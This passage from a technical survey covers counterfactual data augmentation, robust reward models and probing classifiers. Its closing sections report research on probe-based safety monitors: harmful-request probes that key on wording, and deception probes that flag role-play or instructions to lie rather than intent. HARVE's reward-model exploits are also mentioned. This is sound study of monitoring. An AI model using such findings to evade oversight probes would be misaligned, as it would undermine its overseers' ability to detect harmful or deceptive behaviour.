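With human edits, the penalties raised BERT's average accuracy on three other sets of reviews from 89.0% to 90.1%, although accuracy fell by 2 points on one of them. On MNLI, they raised accuracy from 63.5% to 64.7% for BERT and from 71.0% to 72.7% for RoBERTa. But they lowered BERT's accuracy on the original IMDb reviews from 88.9% to 84.7%. Removing either penalty reduced performance. Most of the gains are small, and Fan and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs.

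The first penalty also probably doesn't work for the reason given. "Predictable" and "horror" both indicate a negative review in the original data but indicate nothing in the augmented data. No single weight for either word is best in both environments, so the penalty should discourage the use of both. Restoring the use of "predictable" alone would require something that distinguishes it from "horror", such as further edits that change "predictable".

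### Using edited examples as tests

Incomplete edits do less damage in a test set, because the model doesn't learn from them. A test in which nobody changes "predictable" can't show whether a classifier uses the word, but it doesn't train the classifier to ignore it. Gardner and colleagues (2020) developed contrast sets for testing models. Researchers who know the task make small edits to test examples, usually ones that change the correct answer, and check whether the model's answer changes with it. According to Huang and colleagues, writing each edited example took 1 to 3 minutes for most data sets, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand.

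A model can do well on ordinary test examples and much worse on edited versions of them. The linear classifier trained on 1,700 original film reviews correctly classified 80.0% of the original test reviews but only 51.0% of their revised versions. It therefore classified both versions correctly for between 31% and 51% of the reviews. BERT fine-tuned on all of SNLI correctly classified 90.4% of ordinary pairs but only 54.3% of pairs with revised premises.

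A low score on edited examples shows that a model fails on examples that differ only slightly from ones it gets right. It doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut, since the edited text may be odd or harder to understand. Huang and colleagues saw no clear value in training on crowdsourced edits, but they still recommend adding them to test sets. Testing on edits requires only a model's answers, so investigators can apply it to current language models without training them.

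## Counterfactual text generated by models

A program can revise thousands of reviews in an hour, far more than people can. But some of the revisions will be wrong, and unless someone checks them, the mistakes go into the training data.

A program can change a nuisance attribute of a text, one that should not affect the label, while keeping the label the same. Kaushik and colleagues' workers changed the label instead. Either kind of edit can break a spurious correlation. For example, if most reviews of horror films are negative, a program can rewrite negative horror reviews as positive ones or as negative reviews of comedies.

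Failed edits do more damage when they are meant to change the label than when they are meant to change another attribute, such as genre. If a program tries to make a negative review positive and fails, the training data contain a negative review labelled positive. A failed attempt to turn a horror review into a comedy review produces a near copy of the original, and the label is still right. Changing the genre also leaves words like "predictable" in negative reviews, so the classifier doesn't learn to ignore them. But it only removes the label's correlation with genre, whereas changing the label works against spurious attributes that nobody has identified.

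### Replacing words with their antonyms

To change a review's sentiment, a program has to find the words that determine it. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) starts with a logistic regression on word lists and takes the words with the largest coefficients. Some of these are spurious. In a set of Kindle book reviews, "free" had a coefficient of −1.41 because it was common in negative reviews such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me".

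To separate words like "boring" from words like "free", the method looks for two texts with opposite labels, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film", that become nearly identical when one strongly weighted word is deleted from each. It compares the remaining words using BERT's vectors and counts a deleted word as causal if its best match scores above 0.95. In the film reviews, this picked out 32 words, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them were causal. It missed many others, since the annotators found 282 causal words in the vocabulary of the full-length reviews.

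The program then replaces every causal word in a review with an antonym from an online dictionary and reverses the label. The only check on an antonym is that its coefficient in the original classifier has the opposite sign. The table shows the percentage accuracy of logistic regression on the full-length film reviews, with Kaushik and colleagues' human edits as the second test.

| Training data | Original reviews | Human-edited reviews |
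|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| With antonyms, words found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| With antonyms, 65 words chosen by people | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| With antonyms, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| With human edits | 81.8 | 86.9 |

Cutting the augmented training sets to the size of the original one changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Wang and Culotta say the new classifier loses accuracy on original reviews because it no longer uses spurious correlations that still hold there. That can't be the whole explanation, because the human edits weakened the same correlations without lowering accuracy. Errors in the generated reviews probably cause much of the loss. However, performance levelled off once people had chosen about 100 words, which is far less work than rewriting 1,707 reviews.

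Replacing words with their antonyms often fails to reverse the meaning of a sentence. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. In one, a reviewer who "unfortunately" had to rent a games console to play a game he loved became one who "fortunately" had to rent it, and the review was still positive. In another, "joke" was replaced with "well" in a sentence about a joke that "is dead before it's delivered". Even when the replacement works, it is always the same type of edit, and Joshi and He found that training on single-word replacements can make a model worse at handling other types.

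### Rewriting whole sentences

Howard and colleagues allow much larger changes. Their method extracts the things a sentence is about, such as "movie" and "plot devices", by linking its words to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. These are mostly nouns and carry little sentiment. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on positive film reviews then writes a new sentence that has to contain them. To make a positive sentence negative, the method uses a version fine-tuned on negative reviews. The program looks for the sentence $y$ that maximises

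$$p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_j (1 - C_j)$$

where $p$ is the probability under the fine-tuned model and $x$ is the opening of the original sentence. $C_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th required phrase appears and 0 otherwise, and a large $\lambda$ makes omissions costly. In one version, $x$ is only the first word. In the other, it is the longest opening that a separate sentiment classifier rates as neutral. The second version therefore produces nothing for a sentence like "Long, boring, blasphemous", which begins with its opinion.

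The method does not check that the finished sentence has the intended sentiment. The researchers judged 50 examples without knowing which method had produced them. Sentiment had changed in 46% of the sentences with neutral openings, 40% of those with one-word openings and 28% of those made with Wang and Culotta's antonyms. Ungrammatical sentences also counted as failures, so not all the failures were mislabelled.

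Such failures could weaken good evidence as well as bad. Suppose "dreadful" appears only in negative reviews, and a program tries to rewrite all of them as positive. If 46% of the attempts succeed and the rest keep "dreadful" but are labelled positive anyway, only about 65% of the texts containing the word, including the originals, are labelled negative.

The generator can also introduce its own associations. One sentence called a motorcycle the worst part of a video game. The rewritten version praised it as "the best part of the film" and "a game changer", which satisfied the requirement to mention "game" but changed the subject. GPT-2 had learned from film reviews, so it wrote about a film. Another rewritten sentence praised Jean Renoir, whom the original had not mentioned. If a generator often mentions the same director when writing praise, a classifier can learn to treat his name as a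 sign of a good review.

The next table compares training sets that each contain 8,173 sentences from film reviews. In all but the first row, 2,203 of these sentences are counterfactuals. The classifier is RoBERTa, and the figures are percentage accuracy averaged over 30 runs.

| Source of counterfactuals | IMDB | Human-edited IMDB | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 92.1 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
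| Antonyms | 92.7 | 94.2 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| GPT-2, neutral opening | 92.9 | 94.8 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| People | 93.1 | 96.1 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

On other kinds of text, GPT-2's sentences helped slightly more than the same number of ordinary ones. The antonyms helped about as much as ordinary sentences or less, except on Amazon reviews. Accuracy on SST-2, another collection of film reviews, rose from 90.3% to 92.0% with GPT-2's sentences. That gain is hard to interpret because Howard and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 on all of SST-2, including the test sentences.

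The required phrases seem to matter. Without them, GPT-2 wrote new sentences with the opposite sentiment, and accuracy was lower on every test except IMDB. This suggests that the benefit comes partly from keeping the subject matter the same, and not only from having more varied text. However, generated data can take more resources to produce than the same amount of ordinary labelled data. Generating the sentences took 75 minutes on 32 graphics processors, or 40 processor-hours, while labelling an ordinary review may take almost no work if its author has already given a star rating.

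### Moving a review to another domain

In domain adaptation, a classifier trained on one domain has to work on another that has few or no labelled examples. One approach is to generate the missing examples by changing a text's domain and keeping its label. *DoCoGen* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2022) does this with unlabelled text from several domains. For example, it turned a complaint about a knife into one about an iPod.

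It first removes words typical of the original domain. For a word $w$ and a domain $D$, it computes

$$\rho(w, D) = P(D \mid w)\left(1 - \frac{H(D \mid w)}{\log N}\right)$$

where $P(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a text containing $w$ comes from $D$, assuming all $N$ domains are equally common. The entropy $H(D \mid w)$ is zero if the word occurs in only one domain and $\log N$ if it is equally common in all of them. To move a text from $D$ to $D'$, the system masks every word for which $\rho(w, D) - \rho(w, D')$ exceeds a threshold, such as 0.08, and then does the same for phrases of two and three words.

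Suppose there are four domains, and a text containing "knife" has an 85% chance of being a kitchen review and a 5% chance of coming from each of the other three. Then $\rho$ is 0.49 for kitchen and 0.03 for electronics, so the system masks "knife" when moving a review from kitchen to electronics. "Excellent" is equally common in all four domains, so its score is zero and the system keeps it. The system also keeps a word that is equally common in kitchen and electronics reviews but rare elsewhere, because the word suits the new domain.

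T5, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, then completes the review from the masked text and a vector that represents a domain. During training, it reconstructs reviews from their masked versions and the vector for their own domain, so it needs neither sentiment labels nor pairs of matching reviews. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers replace that vector with the one for the new domain.

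A filter then discards a generated text if a classifier assigns it to the wrong domain, if it has fewer than four words, or if it shares less than 25% of its words with the original, but it doesn't check the label. The method relies on sentiment words being common to many domains, which isn't always true. For example, when the system turned a film review into an airline review, it changed "well-paced and interesting" to "well-groomed and professional". The sentiment stayed the same only because T5 happened to generate a suitable replacement.

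Five people rated 60 generated reviews. They placed 93% in the intended domain and judged 80% to have the intended sentiment. They agreed with the recorded sentiment of the original reviews only 88% of the time, so the rewriting accounts for perhaps 8 of the 20 points of disagreement on the generated reviews.

Calderon and colleagues then trained T5 classifiers on 100 labelled reviews from one domain, plus 16 rewritten versions of each. The table gives average accuracy for sentiment and F1 for a second task, identifying the intent of messages in online help conversations. The generator had unlabelled text from the test domain in the "seen" setting but not in the "unseen" one.

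| Added training data | Sentiment, seen | Sentiment, unseen | Intent, seen | Intent, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 80.5 | 71.6 | 70.7 |
| Random words replaced | 79.0 | 81.5 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| Random words replaced, using domain vectors | 79.5 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| DoCoGen | 81.5 | 82.1 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| DoCoGen with filter | 81.8 | 82.8 | 75.1 | 74.4 |
| Real examples from the test domain | 86.6 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

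DoCoGen's advantage over random replacement suggests that changing the domain helps beyond adding text. For sentiment in unseen domains, however, random replacement also produced most of the improvement. The gains varied a lot between pairs of domains. With the filter, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 81.4% for a classifier trained on kitchen reviews and tested on airline reviews, but only from 69.4% to 71.1% for one trained on airline reviews and tested on DVD reviews.

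DoCoGen stopped helping once the plain classifier had enough labelled reviews to exceed about 85%, so the method is most useful when labels are scarce. Current language models can classify reviews without any labelled examples, so DoCoGen is probably more useful for specialised tasks than for product reviews.

### Prompting a model to rewrite

A large language model can change a text's style or subject from a written instruction, without masking or special training, but it is hard to ensure that it changes nothing else. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) describes a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model asked to rewrite another patient's note in her style might add a high blood pressure reading. The new note would be medically false, because the high readings in her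 notes come from her patients' condition rather than her style.

Their remedy is to give the model other information about the patient, such as test results and medications. If $X(c)$ is the note that caregiver $c$ would have written, $C$ is the actual caregiver and $M$ is this extra information, the method assumes that

$$X(c) \perp C \mid M$$

In other words, once $M$ is known, knowing which caregiver a patient saw doesn't help predict what $c$ would have written. This is the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding. It fails if, for example, the most experienced doctor sees patients who look sicker than their test results suggest.

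Feder and colleagues tested prompting on restaurant reviews from CEBaB, a collection that records separate ratings for food, service, noise and ambiance. They selected reviews so that mentioning the food at all had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall rating. For each review, they found others with similar ratings that differed in whether they mentioned food, and asked a language model to rewrite the review in the style of those examples. Without the food rating, a model adding a comment about the food would have to invent whether the food was good.

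Matched rewriting raised accuracy under the spurious correlation from 64% to 75%. Asking the model to create more examples without matching lowered it to 62%. On the ordinary CEBaB data, matched rewriting lowered accuracy by 1 point, and the unmatched examples lowered it by 5.

### Clinical notes from a different caregiver

For clinical notes, Feder and colleagues used a comparison that economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose two patients have similar medications and test results and had the same caregiver early in their stay, but different caregivers wrote their discharge summaries. The change between the second patient's early note and discharge summary serves as an estimate of what that patient's final caregiver contributes. Adding the change to the first patient's early note gives

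$$\hat{x}_i(c) = x_{i,\text{pre}} + (x_j - x_{j,\text{pre}})$$

where $i$ is the first patient, $j$ the second, and $c$ the caregiver who wrote $j$'s summary. Each $x$ is a vector that a language model computes from a note, so in the main experiment the method produced counterfactual vectors rather than notes that a doctor could read and check. The difference also includes whatever happened to the second patient in hospital. The method assumes that the first patient would have changed in the same way, which similar medications and test results make more plausible but can't guarantee.

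The researchers trained a medical version of BERT on notes from MIMIC-III and tested it on notes from other hospitals. In detecting medical conditions, augmentation raised average precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. Invariant risk minimisation, the MMD penalty and reweighting also helped, but less. Unmatched examples from a language model helped slightly on MIMIC-III but did worse than all these methods on notes from the other hospitals. The results for dividing notes into sections were similar.

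### When augmentation beats reweighting

Reweighting is a simpler way to remove an association between caregiver and diagnosis. It gives more weight to unusual combinations, so that in the weighted data the two are unrelated. A note with diagnosis $y$ and caregiver $c$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y, c)}$$

Suppose two caregivers each write 500 notes, and 90% of one's patients are ill compared with 10% of the other's. The 100 notes with unusual combinations of caregiver and illness status each get a weight of 5, and the other 900 each get about 0.56. Those 100 notes then carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size, usually calculated as $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is about 360 rather than 1,000. If the illness rates were 99% and 1%, it would be about 40.

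Augmentation avoids this loss because every note appears in every caregiver's style. For a classifier $h$ and $K$ caregivers, Feder and colleagues derive a bound that holds with probability $1 - \delta$:

$$R_\perp(h) \le \hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_c d(\hat{P}_c, P_c) + \lambda_{\text{aug}}$$

Here $R_\perp$ is the error rate when caregiver and diagnosis are unrelated, and $\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}$ is the error rate on the augmented training data. The distance $d$ compares the generated notes for caregiver $c$ with the notes $c$ would have written. The last term reflects any difference between the best classifier for the augmented data and the best one for real data. With perfect counterfactuals, the last two terms are zero and 1,000 notes give an effective sample size of 1,000.

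The choice between reweighting and augmentation depends on how strong the association is and how good the generator is. Reweighting becomes more attractive when the association is weak or when there are many notes, because more notes reduce the sampling error but not the errors of a bad generator. In simulations with eight caregivers, augmentation did better than reweighting under strong associations, even when the edits made, on average, only about a fifth of the necessary change.

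Like reweighting, augmentation needs at least some ill patients for each caregiver, because it matches patients who have the same diagnosis. If a caregiver has none, nothing in the data shows how she would describe an ill patient.

### Reward models trained on borrowed answers

Changing the training data is another way to discourage reward models, which score a language model's answers, from favouring length or formatting. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this without generating new text, by borrowing answers written for other prompts and applying two rules. An answer written for the prompt, even one that people rejected in the original comparison, beats a borrowed answer, and two borrowed answers tie. With two other prompts to borrow from, each original comparison produces eight new ones with a winner and six ties.

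An example shows how this weakens a shortcut. Suppose 80% of preferred answers use bold type and 20% of rejected ones do, independently of each other. When only one answer in an original pair uses bold, the bold answer wins 94% of the time. In the eight new comparisons, each answer is as likely to use bold as its opponent, so bold type gives no advantage overall. Adding these comparisons to the original pair lowers the bold answer's win rate to 56%.

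Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. They also trained language models on each reward model's preferences. The language model trained with the new reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% for the one trained with the ordinary reward model.

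The rule that any answer to the prompt beats one borrowed from another prompt can give the wrong label. Suppose a prompt asks for help with a crime and people rejected an answer that complied. If the borrowed answer happens to be a refusal, the rule ranks the harmful answer higher. Training on ties teaches the model not to reward length when both answers are off topic, but a flexible model could learn this and still reward length in relevant answers.

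### Generated answers for reward models

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) combine ties with answers rewritten by a language model. Their method, Crome, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. Gemini then rewrites a weak answer to improve one of these qualities, or a strong answer to make one worse. For training, they label the improved answer as better than the original, and the original as better than the degraded one.

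Improving an answer's clarity may also make it longer, so the new pairs could strengthen a preference for length. To counter this, Crome also places the same pair under an unrelated question and labels it a tie. It does this with the original pairs as well. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

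where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. Nobody has to list the spurious attributes in advance, though someone, in this case Gemini, still has to decide which attributes count as quality. If Gemini mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, the reward model will learn to reward confidence.

After a verification step, a filter keeps the generated pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain. This focuses training on difficult cases, but it could also raise the share of mislabelled pairs, so the verification step matters a great deal. Suppose 10% of the generated pairs are mislabelled and the ordinary model identifies the better answer 80% of the time. Out of every 100 pairs, the model would disagree with the label on 8 mislabelled pairs and 18 correctly labelled ones. If the filter kept only these pairs, 31% of them would be mislabelled.

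The table shows average RewardBench accuracy. A pairwise model compares two answers directly, and a scoring model gives each answer its own score.

| Model | Ordinary training | Borrowed answers | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, scoring | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
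| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, scoring | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome's advantage over borrowed answers came mainly from safety and reasoning. It did worse than borrowed answers on ordinary chat in five of the six cases and on difficult chat in three.

Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model, Crome did best on 21 of the 23 alterations. But its accuracy fell 19.8% from its RewardBench level, compared with 21.5% for borrowed answers, so much of its lead on the altered examples reflects higher overall accuracy rather than greater robustness. Every version of Crome that included ties did better than one trained only on improved and degraded answers.

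The evidence for borrowed answers is somewhat more independent than the evidence for Crome. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the training with borrowed answers and found gains for all six models, though the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model gained only 1.3 points, compared with the 3.5 that Liu and colleagues had reported. Both teams, however, were mainly from Google DeepMind. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also describes borrowing answers as effective. Crome's results come from its own developers, who ran the competing method and reconstructed reWordBench because it had not been released.

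*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that exploits a weakness in reward models, and found severe failures on some types of exploit. To reduce these failures, it uses a small number of such pairs to find the hidden-state directions associated with the exploits, then removes those directions from the weights that compute the score. This requires no further training, and the paper reports that it worked better than fine-tuning.

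## What a probe's accuracy shows about a model

The HARVE method begins by finding directions in the hidden states that indicate an exploit. To test whether hidden states encode a property, investigators usually train a probe, and its accuracy is often high. That accuracy can mislead because the probe may have learned the task from its training examples, using the hidden states only to identify the word it was given. The probe may also have detected a different property that usually accompanies the intended one.

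### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, with probes that sort words into 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random category, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. Each word kept its category wherever it occurred, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence.

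ELMo can't have learned these categories from its training text. A probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's category, which it can do only for words in its own training data.

Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. The control version attaches each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. This choice is again made at random for each word in the vocabulary and stays the same wherever the word appears. The table gives percentage accuracy on both tasks. The simplest probe is linear for the first task and bilinear for the second, which requires comparing pairs of words.

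| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Gap | Grammatical link | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The first three probes were about equally accurate on part of speech. But the two with hidden layers were almost as accurate on random categories, so they could have reached much of their accuracy by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks "selectivity". Researchers who study interventions use the same word for how little an edit disturbs other properties.

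The probes with hidden layers were much larger than they needed to be. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left accuracy on part of speech almost unchanged and lowered accuracy on random categories by 12 points. For the grammatical links, the restricted probe in the table has a penalty on large weights instead of a smaller hidden layer. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time, but it did little to widen the gap for probes with hidden layers.

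The control task also changes how ELMo's layers compare. A linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on the first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, so the second layer was only 0.3 points better than the untrained one. On the control task's random categories, the probe scored about 71% on the first layer, 65% on the second and 76% on the untrained one. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe's success with part of speech there probably depends more on something ELMo learned about grammar.

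A more flexible probe can also make mistakes that a simpler one mostly avoids. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with one hidden layer tended to label "Systems" as a plural proper noun, when it should be singular because it is part of a company's name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the flexible probe combined a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was a name, producing a category that ELMo itself may not represent.

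### Choosing what to randomise

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to the control task, because "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas the control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common category for unfamiliar words. Real part-of-speech tagging also requires attention to context, so the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels are random.

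Control accuracy also depends on the model's hidden states, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods it compared when the model's weights were random. The probe needs to recognise each word before it can recall the word's random label, and some hidden states make that easier than others. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers depends on this difference. A small gap between task accuracy and control accuracy can therefore mean that the probe is too powerful, that words are easy to identify from the hidden states, or both.

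Researchers still use control tasks, and some have adapted them to test for shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on probes that predict from a hidden state whether the model will succeed on a question. Success is more common for hidden states from some positions in the text than from others, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control shuffles the labels among hidden states from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes.

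The measure here is AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than the position.

Control tasks give the clearest results on artificial problems, where the investigator knows exactly what a model has to keep track of. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a parity task, in which the model tracks whether a count is odd or even. Control probes with the same capacity and training as the real probes, but with shuffled labels, stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. The real probes were therefore probably reading parity from the model rather than computing it themselves.

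The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating a large gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on shuffled or random ones as a sign that the hidden states encode the target property. Shuffling or randomising the labels breaks their connection with the target property, but also with everything correlated with it. In the earlier example of "The boys with the keys", a probe that detects the grammatical number of "keys" instead of "boys" could therefore do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

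### Why a probe uses the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use the wrong feature even when the right feature is always sufficient and the wrong one doesn't improve the probe's accuracy.

The assumed conditions are about as favourable to the probe as possible. The hidden state has one set of features that depends on the property and a separate set that doesn't, and the first set is enough for a linear probe to classify every training example correctly. The problem comes from how the probe is trained. Many linear probes may classify all the examples correctly, and a standard procedure, maximum-margin training, picks the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest example.

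For example, let $z_s$ be a feature that depends only on the subject of the sentence and $z_n$ one that depends only on the nearest noun. Both are positive for plural and negative for singular. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of four kinds of sentence.

| Sentence begins | Subject | $z_s$ | $z_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys with the keys | Plural | 1 | 1 |
| The boys with the key | Plural | 3 | −1 |
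| The boy with the key | Singular | −1 | −1 |
| The boy with the keys | Singular | −3 | 1 |

The sign of $z_s$ always gives the right answer, while the sign of $z_n$ is right half the time, no better than guessing. A linear probe computes $w_s z_s + w_n z_n$ and predicts "plural" if the result is positive. If the weights are scaled so that $w_s^2 + w_n^2 = 1$, the absolute value of the result is the example's distance from the probe's decision boundary.

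A probe that uses only $z_s$ has a margin of 1, because the first and third kinds of sentence lie at that distance. Giving both features equal weight puts all four kinds at a distance of $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, the largest possible margin. Maximum-margin training therefore produces a probe that relies on the nearest noun as much as on the subject. This probe classifies every training sentence correctly, but on a new sentence with $z_s = 1$ and $z_n = -2$, it would predict "singular" for a plural subject.

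The nearest noun helps the probe here because it agrees with the subject in the sentences closest to the boundary, where the subject's signal is weakest. Kumar and colleagues' result is more general. If the irrelevant features can separate the two classes among the examples nearest to the ideal probe's boundary, the trained probe will give those features some weight, even if they don't separate the classes anywhere else.

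The proof covers only linear probes trained in this way. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough on linearly separable examples, but researchers usually stop earlier or penalise large weights, so the size of the effect in practice has to be measured. The result also concerns the easiest case, in which the right feature has no noise. When that feature is noisy, a correlated one also improves accuracy, as in Kaushik and colleagues' regression model.

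### Probes for harmful requests

Some researchers have proposed using probes as safety monitors, for instance to detect requests for help with a crime. These probes often score above 98% on test examples from the same data sets as their training examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replicated those scores in *False Sense of Security* and then tested the probes on other data sets.

The probes were trained on harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, usually a set of ordinary instructions called Alpaca. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained with harmful requests from ForbiddenQuestions scored 99.4% on held-out examples from the same two sources, but it detected only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench, two other collections. A probe trained with harmful requests from BeaverTailsEval detected 13.0% and 16.7% of them, respectively.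 Probes for smaller models failed in the same way, though some detected up to about 43%.

As in the hospital problem, the source of a request predicted its label perfectly in training, so any difference between the collections was as useful to the probe as harmfulness. Wang and colleagues found that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the original data sets, mostly above 95%. The probes therefore hadn't needed any information from the hidden states beyond the wording of the requests.

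To see what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each request and keep its form. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests in a different form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so they had apparently learned a style of request. Particular words also mattered, since the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process".

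The probe could fit its training data without using information about harm, so these results don't show that the models' hidden states lack that information. Including harmless requests in the same style in the training set might have produced a better probe. This is the same remedy as adding counterfactual text to a classifier's training data.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) offers evidence that probes can extract more than surface cues. Its probes predict which kinds of capability a request needs, and its hardest test has 220 requests worded to suggest the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each classifier predicted the full combination of capabilities correctly. The last three classifiers use only the text, and E5 is a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.

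| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Probe on Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 62.3 |
| Single words | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Short phrases | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1 | 37.3 |

The probes' lead over the text classifiers was larger on the misleading requests, so the probes must have used something that the text classifiers missed. But the probes also lost 30 to 34 points, which suggests that they relied partly on the same cues. A probe's accuracy can come from both the intended property and its correlates, and one overall score on ordinary examples doesn't separate them.

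### Probes for deception

The same problem is harder to solve when the property is deception, because researchers disagree about what counts as deception. They usually produce the training data by instructing a model to lie or by giving it a character with a reason to lie. The examples labelled "deceptive" differ from the honest ones in their instructions, tone and whether the statements are true.

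Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two such probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both in 2025, one on statements completed under instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other on role-play. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that lead the model to produce false or deceptive-sounding text without trying to fool anyone. In one, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene and has to recite the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."

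Both probes classified 87% to 100% of these recitals as deceptive. They did the same for sarcastic answers and for answers in a game that allows only wrong ones. When the model answered as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other probe flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play, false statements or the topic of deception rather than intent to deceive.

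It remains unclear which of these it is. The probes flagged fewer than 36% of answers in which the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie, even though the topic was still deception. They also did well when the model played a visiting alien, but the sample answer from that test correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there may have been few false statements to detect. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for probes other than these two.

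Another experiment suggests that some probes detect the instruction to lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The models answered factual questions under a prompt asking for either honest or deliberately false answers, and the probes distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. When told to answer falsely, however, the models still gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of cases, and the probes scored these cases just as high as the real lies.

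That might still be useful to someone who wants to know whether a model has been instructed to deceive, but it is a different property from the labeled one. The probes also transferred badly. For the largest model, a probe trained on these questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on a benchmark in which the model contradicts its own apparent beliefs. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

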